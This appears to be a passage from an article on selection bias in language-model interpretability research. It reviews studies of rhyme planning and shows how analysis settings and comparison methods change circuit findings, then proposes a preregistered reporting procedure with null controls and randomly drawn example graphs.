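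Selected examples can still prove that a mechanism exists if the evidence for each one is strong. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features made the model answer "Sacramento", one of 50 state capitals. Irrelevant features would be very unlikely to do that by chance, even in ten attempts. The team also chose its labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so it couldn't adjust them to fit the results. Selection does more damage when each test is weak. If a test wrongly finds a mechanism on 5 percent of prompts, ten attempts have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false discovery.

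Selected examples can't show that a mechanism is typical. Suppose a researcher traces 100 prompts, gets 25 clear graphs and finds a state step in all 25. The model may have used the same step on all of the other 75 prompts or on none, so the true share could be anywhere from 25 to 100 percent. Tracing 10,000 prompts would leave the same range if only a quarter of the graphs were clear. The clear graphs may also be unrepresentative, because simple mechanisms may be easier to trace.

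### Planning ahead in poems and elsewhere

Lindsey and colleagues' study of rhyming is a case study that others have since tested more widely. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break before the second line. Suppressing these features and injecting one for "green" changed the final word only when the team did so at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, which suggests that the model had been writing the line to end with that word.

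The team injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70 percent of the time. If each poem counts as one independent observation, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 50 to 84 percent. But this measures how often the model follows an inserted plan. The team found the model's own planned-word features in only about half of the poems it examined, and it couldn't tell whether the model had no plan in the others or had one that the transcoder missed.

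Hanna and Ameisen say a model plans only if it meets two conditions. The first is forward planning, in which an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it later. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits that word. Predicting a future word from the model's activity isn't enough to show planning, because the model may not use that information.

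They tested this on Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Three of their tasks require a short function word that depends on the word after it:

| Task | Prompts | Example of a planned phrase | Result for the less common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | 458 | "an accountant" | The 14B model used "an" correctly over 80% of the time, while the 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a" |
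| "is" or "are" | 360 | "is 1" | The 8B and 14B models always used "is" correctly, while smaller ones mostly failed |
| "el" or "la" (Spanish) | 411 | "el pulpo" | No model used "la" correctly more than 60% of the time |

The correct article is "a" on 353 of the 458 prompts in the first task, so a model that always outputs "a" reaches 77 percent overall accuracy without planning. Hanna and Ameisen avoided this problem by reporting results for each form separately.

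Setting the planning features to zero made the models worse at producing "an". Multiplying these features by five on prompts the models had got wrong made the models much better at it, while multiplying the same number of randomly chosen features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect on the Spanish task, mainly because the models had few planning features there. A case study of the accountant prompt in the 14B model would have been accurate, but it would not have shown how much the result depends on model size and language.

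For rhyming, the team generated 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14B model completed about 60 percent of them with a perfect rhyme. The team then took couplets the models had rhymed successfully, suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, and strengthened the features for another sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which is good evidence of forward planning.

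To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original second line and from the one written under the intervention. They then had the model finish each line while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had composed the line written under the intervention to fit the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often when finishing that line. It produced the rhyme about equally often for both lines. They conclude that these models plan rhymes forward but show little backward planning.

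In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,050 first lines from ten rhyme families. They steered the models by adding the average difference in activity between two rhyme families at a single token. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

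To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, so that only the rest of the second line could suggest a rhyme. All 23 models supplied a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. When the second line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme family, the models completed it with a word from that family at similar rates. They call implicit planning "a universal mechanism".

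The difference between the two tests could explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word, which may have limited the effect of the wording before it. Maar and colleagues removed the steering's influence on that choice, so their test may be more sensitive. But a line could pass their test even if the model began preparing the rhyme only a word or two before the end. Hanna and Ameisen found this kind of short-range preparation, such as writing "in the" to set up "night", in only a small minority of couplets. Maar and colleagues also chose the layer and token position with the largest intended effect for each model and pair of rhymes. Unless a researcher makes that choice on separate prompts, the reported success rate will be somewhat too high.

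The line break's role in planning seems to be less general than planning itself. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested the line break in four smaller open models and found no such effect. He tested 444 pairs of a prompt and an injected rhyme group, and 247 showed a detectable effect. In all 247, the injection worked best at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word.

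Jacopin searched for features that directly promote rhyming words, so he could have missed features that represent a plan in another way. He therefore also ran a test without a transcoder, replacing all the activity at the line break with activity from a closely matched poem with a different rhyme. This moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, so the line break contributes very little in these models. But the test left the last word of the preceding line unchanged, where Maar and colleagues had the most success.

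A negative result on one prompt also does not show that a model never plans. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the original carrot prompt to a version of Gemma-2-2B trained to follow instructions. The model ended its line with "habit", and they found no evidence that it had planned to. This shows only that the same prompt can lead to a rhyme without detectable planning.

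None of the later studies tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they don't refute the original finding. They suggest that many models represent a rhyme well before they produce it. It is less clear how far models shape the rest of the line around that rhyme. The special role of the line break appears in only some of the models.

### Selection through the settings

A battery makes it harder to choose a convenient prompt, but the researcher still has to choose how to turn thousands of scores into one map. Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits from seven combinations of settings on the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama. They measured each circuit's overlap with the median circuit, the most central of the seven, and found that one had a Jaccard index of only 0.086.

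The two circuits came from the same version of EAP-IG but differed in two settings. One used the median to aggregate scores and took its replacement values from corrupted prompts. The other summed the scores and used average values as replacements. The circuits had 10 and 28 edges, so an index of 0.086 means they shared just three. Yet they disagreed with the full model almost equally often, on 20 and 19 percent of prompts. A researcher could have published either and defended it with nearly the same performance figure.

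The published sizes and overlaps show that the aggregation mattered more than the replacement values. A third circuit, found using a sum and corrupted values, had 16 edges. Its index of 0.571 with the 28-edge circuit means that the larger circuit contained all 16, so changing only the replacement values removed 12 edges and added none. The circuit based on the median can share at most three edges with this third circuit, so changing only the aggregation replaced most of the edges.

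Settings can have an equally large effect on interventions. When Jacopin replaced the injected feature with another for one combination of model and transcoder, the largest increase in the target word's probability went from 3.5 times the baseline to 33,860 times. The baseline was about 3 in 10 million, so even the larger increase brought the probability to only 0.9 percent. Reporting only the ratio would suggest a dramatic change in behaviour, even though the model would still almost never produce the word.

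One response is to keep only the edges that survive every setting, as Parekh does in *CIRCUS*. In his main example, three settings gave graphs of 625, 6,917 and 25,478 edges. The consensus graph also had 625 edges, so it was just the smallest of the three. Comparing it with the other two added nothing, because they contained all the same edges and many more.

The comparison was more informative with a grid of 25 combinations of node and edge thresholds, which left only 180 edges. These retained 72 percent of the full graph's influence on the output, compared with 78 percent for the 625 edges. But all 25 versions start from the same graph and differ only in their pruning thresholds, so an edge that the transcoder wrongly introduces could survive in every version.

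The evidence that these edges matter also depended on how Parekh corrupted the model's activity. On 20 prompts, he disrupted a random half of the model's layer-and-position slots, then restored those in the consensus. When he set the disrupted slots to zero, restoring the consensus slots worked better than restoring matched alternatives on 17 prompts. When he used activity from another prompt instead, it worked better on only 13, which could easily happen by chance, and the average advantage was smaller but still positive. Reporting only the zeroing test would have made the result look much more robust.

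Researchers also choose how to compare circuits. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75 percent of the weights were zero, listing the ten attention heads with the most connections in each model's circuit. The lists had a Jaccard index of 0.666, or about eight shared heads.

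Many heads were tied, however, and the software broke ties by taking heads in numerical order. Both models number their heads the same way, so the same heads tended to fill the remaining places on each list. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.028, or about half a shared head, although the circuits and scores had not changed. A third comparison, based on groups of connections, gave 0.163, but randomly drawn groups gave 0.155.

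A high overlap index can also mean little without a random baseline. When Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit twice from the same sparse model, the index was 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77.

They also varied what they extracted, from a compact circuit to wider graphs that included more surrounding connections. Some conclusions were stable. For example, the ranking of training procedures by circuit size stayed the same across repeated extractions. But for circuits chosen to stay within a fixed loss in performance, the ranking changed when they raised the permitted loss from 0.04 to 0.08. A claim that one training procedure produces smaller circuits could therefore depend on a threshold that readers might not notice.

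### A reporting procedure

To cover most of these choices, the researcher should write and date the plan before running the main analysis, a practice called preregistration.

| Step | Selection it prevents |
|---|---|
| Fix the rule for sampling prompts and their corrupted partners | Choosing pairs because they give clear or large effects |
| Count every prompt tried and every prompt dropped | Hiding failures by reporting only the prompts that remain |
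| Choose settings and labels on separate data | Tuning the estimator, threshold or labels to the final results |
| Run null controls | Presenting something the method always finds as a discovery |
| Draw example graphs at random | Showing only the graphs that fit the explanation |
| Release the scores for every prompt | Hiding results under other averages and metrics |

The sampling rule should be specific enough for another team to build the same battery, including the random seed if the rule involves chance. A researcher could still build batteries for five behaviours and publish only the one that works. To prevent that, the researcher has to list all five in the plan before tracing any of them, and report what happened to each in the paper.

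Suppose a researcher builds 2,000 prompt pairs and drops 80 because the two capitals start with the same token. Of the remaining 1,920 graphs, 1,200 show a state step, 400 do not, and 320 have too many error nodes to tell. The success rate is 75 percent (1,200 / 1,600) without the unclear graphs, 62.5 percent if they all count as failures, and 79.2 percent if they all count as successes. The paper should report the range from 62.5 to 79.2 percent alongside the 75 percent. It should also list the 80 dropped pairs, which the range does not include.

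Settings, like edges, are chosen on the discovery prompts and tested on the held-out prompts. If several combinations of settings work about equally well, as they did for Méloux and colleagues, it is better to report the final result under all of them. Méloux and colleagues recommend disclosing when a mechanism appears only under particular settings.

The plan should cover even details that seem too small to mention. Sheng and Fu's list of what to report includes the type of graph, the pruning threshold, the rule for breaking ties, the random baseline and the level at which circuits are compared. The plan should also name the main metric. Parekh committed in advance to measuring the rank correlation between how consistently an edge appeared and how much removing it changed the graph, and found a modest correlation of 0.29. Without that commitment, he could easily have left the figure out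 or chosen a more flattering measure.

**Null controls.** A null control is a case with nothing to discover, such as the random networks discussed earlier. Jacopin used two altered versions of Gemma 2 2B. The largest increase in the target word's probability was 3.5-fold with random weights and 99-fold with the trained weights shuffled. The trained model reached almost 10 million-fold, so that result is clearly not an artefact of the procedure. But three of his seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme never exceeded 17-fold. Those three used other models, so comparing them with the controls is rough, but the shuffled model's 99-fold increase gives good reason to doubt that a 17-fold increase means much.

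Testing an untrained model won't reveal every artefact. Jacopin also injected random features into trained models, and 25 of 30 each had their largest effect on their favoured word at the last token, as the rhyme features did. Features influence the next word most directly at that position, so the position alone is not evidence about rhyming. The rhyme features stood out because their effects were much larger, though in one of the three cases the difference was only about fourfold.

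**Example graphs.** The clearest graph is often the best one for explaining a mechanism. The researcher can include it, label it as selected, and add ten graphs drawn at random with a seed fixed in advance, so that readers can see how unusual the main example is. If only a quarter of the graphs are clear, the random ten will typically include two or three clear ones, and the chance that all ten are clear is about one in a million. If a behaviour rarely fails, it makes sense to draw some graphs separately from the prompts where the predicted mechanism was missing.

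The researcher should release the saved scores and outputs for every prompt, including those excluded from the analysis. Other people can then replace a sum with a median, move the threshold or break ties differently without running the model again. Testing an estimator or a corrupted prompt that the researcher never ran requires new runs, so the researcher should release the code too.
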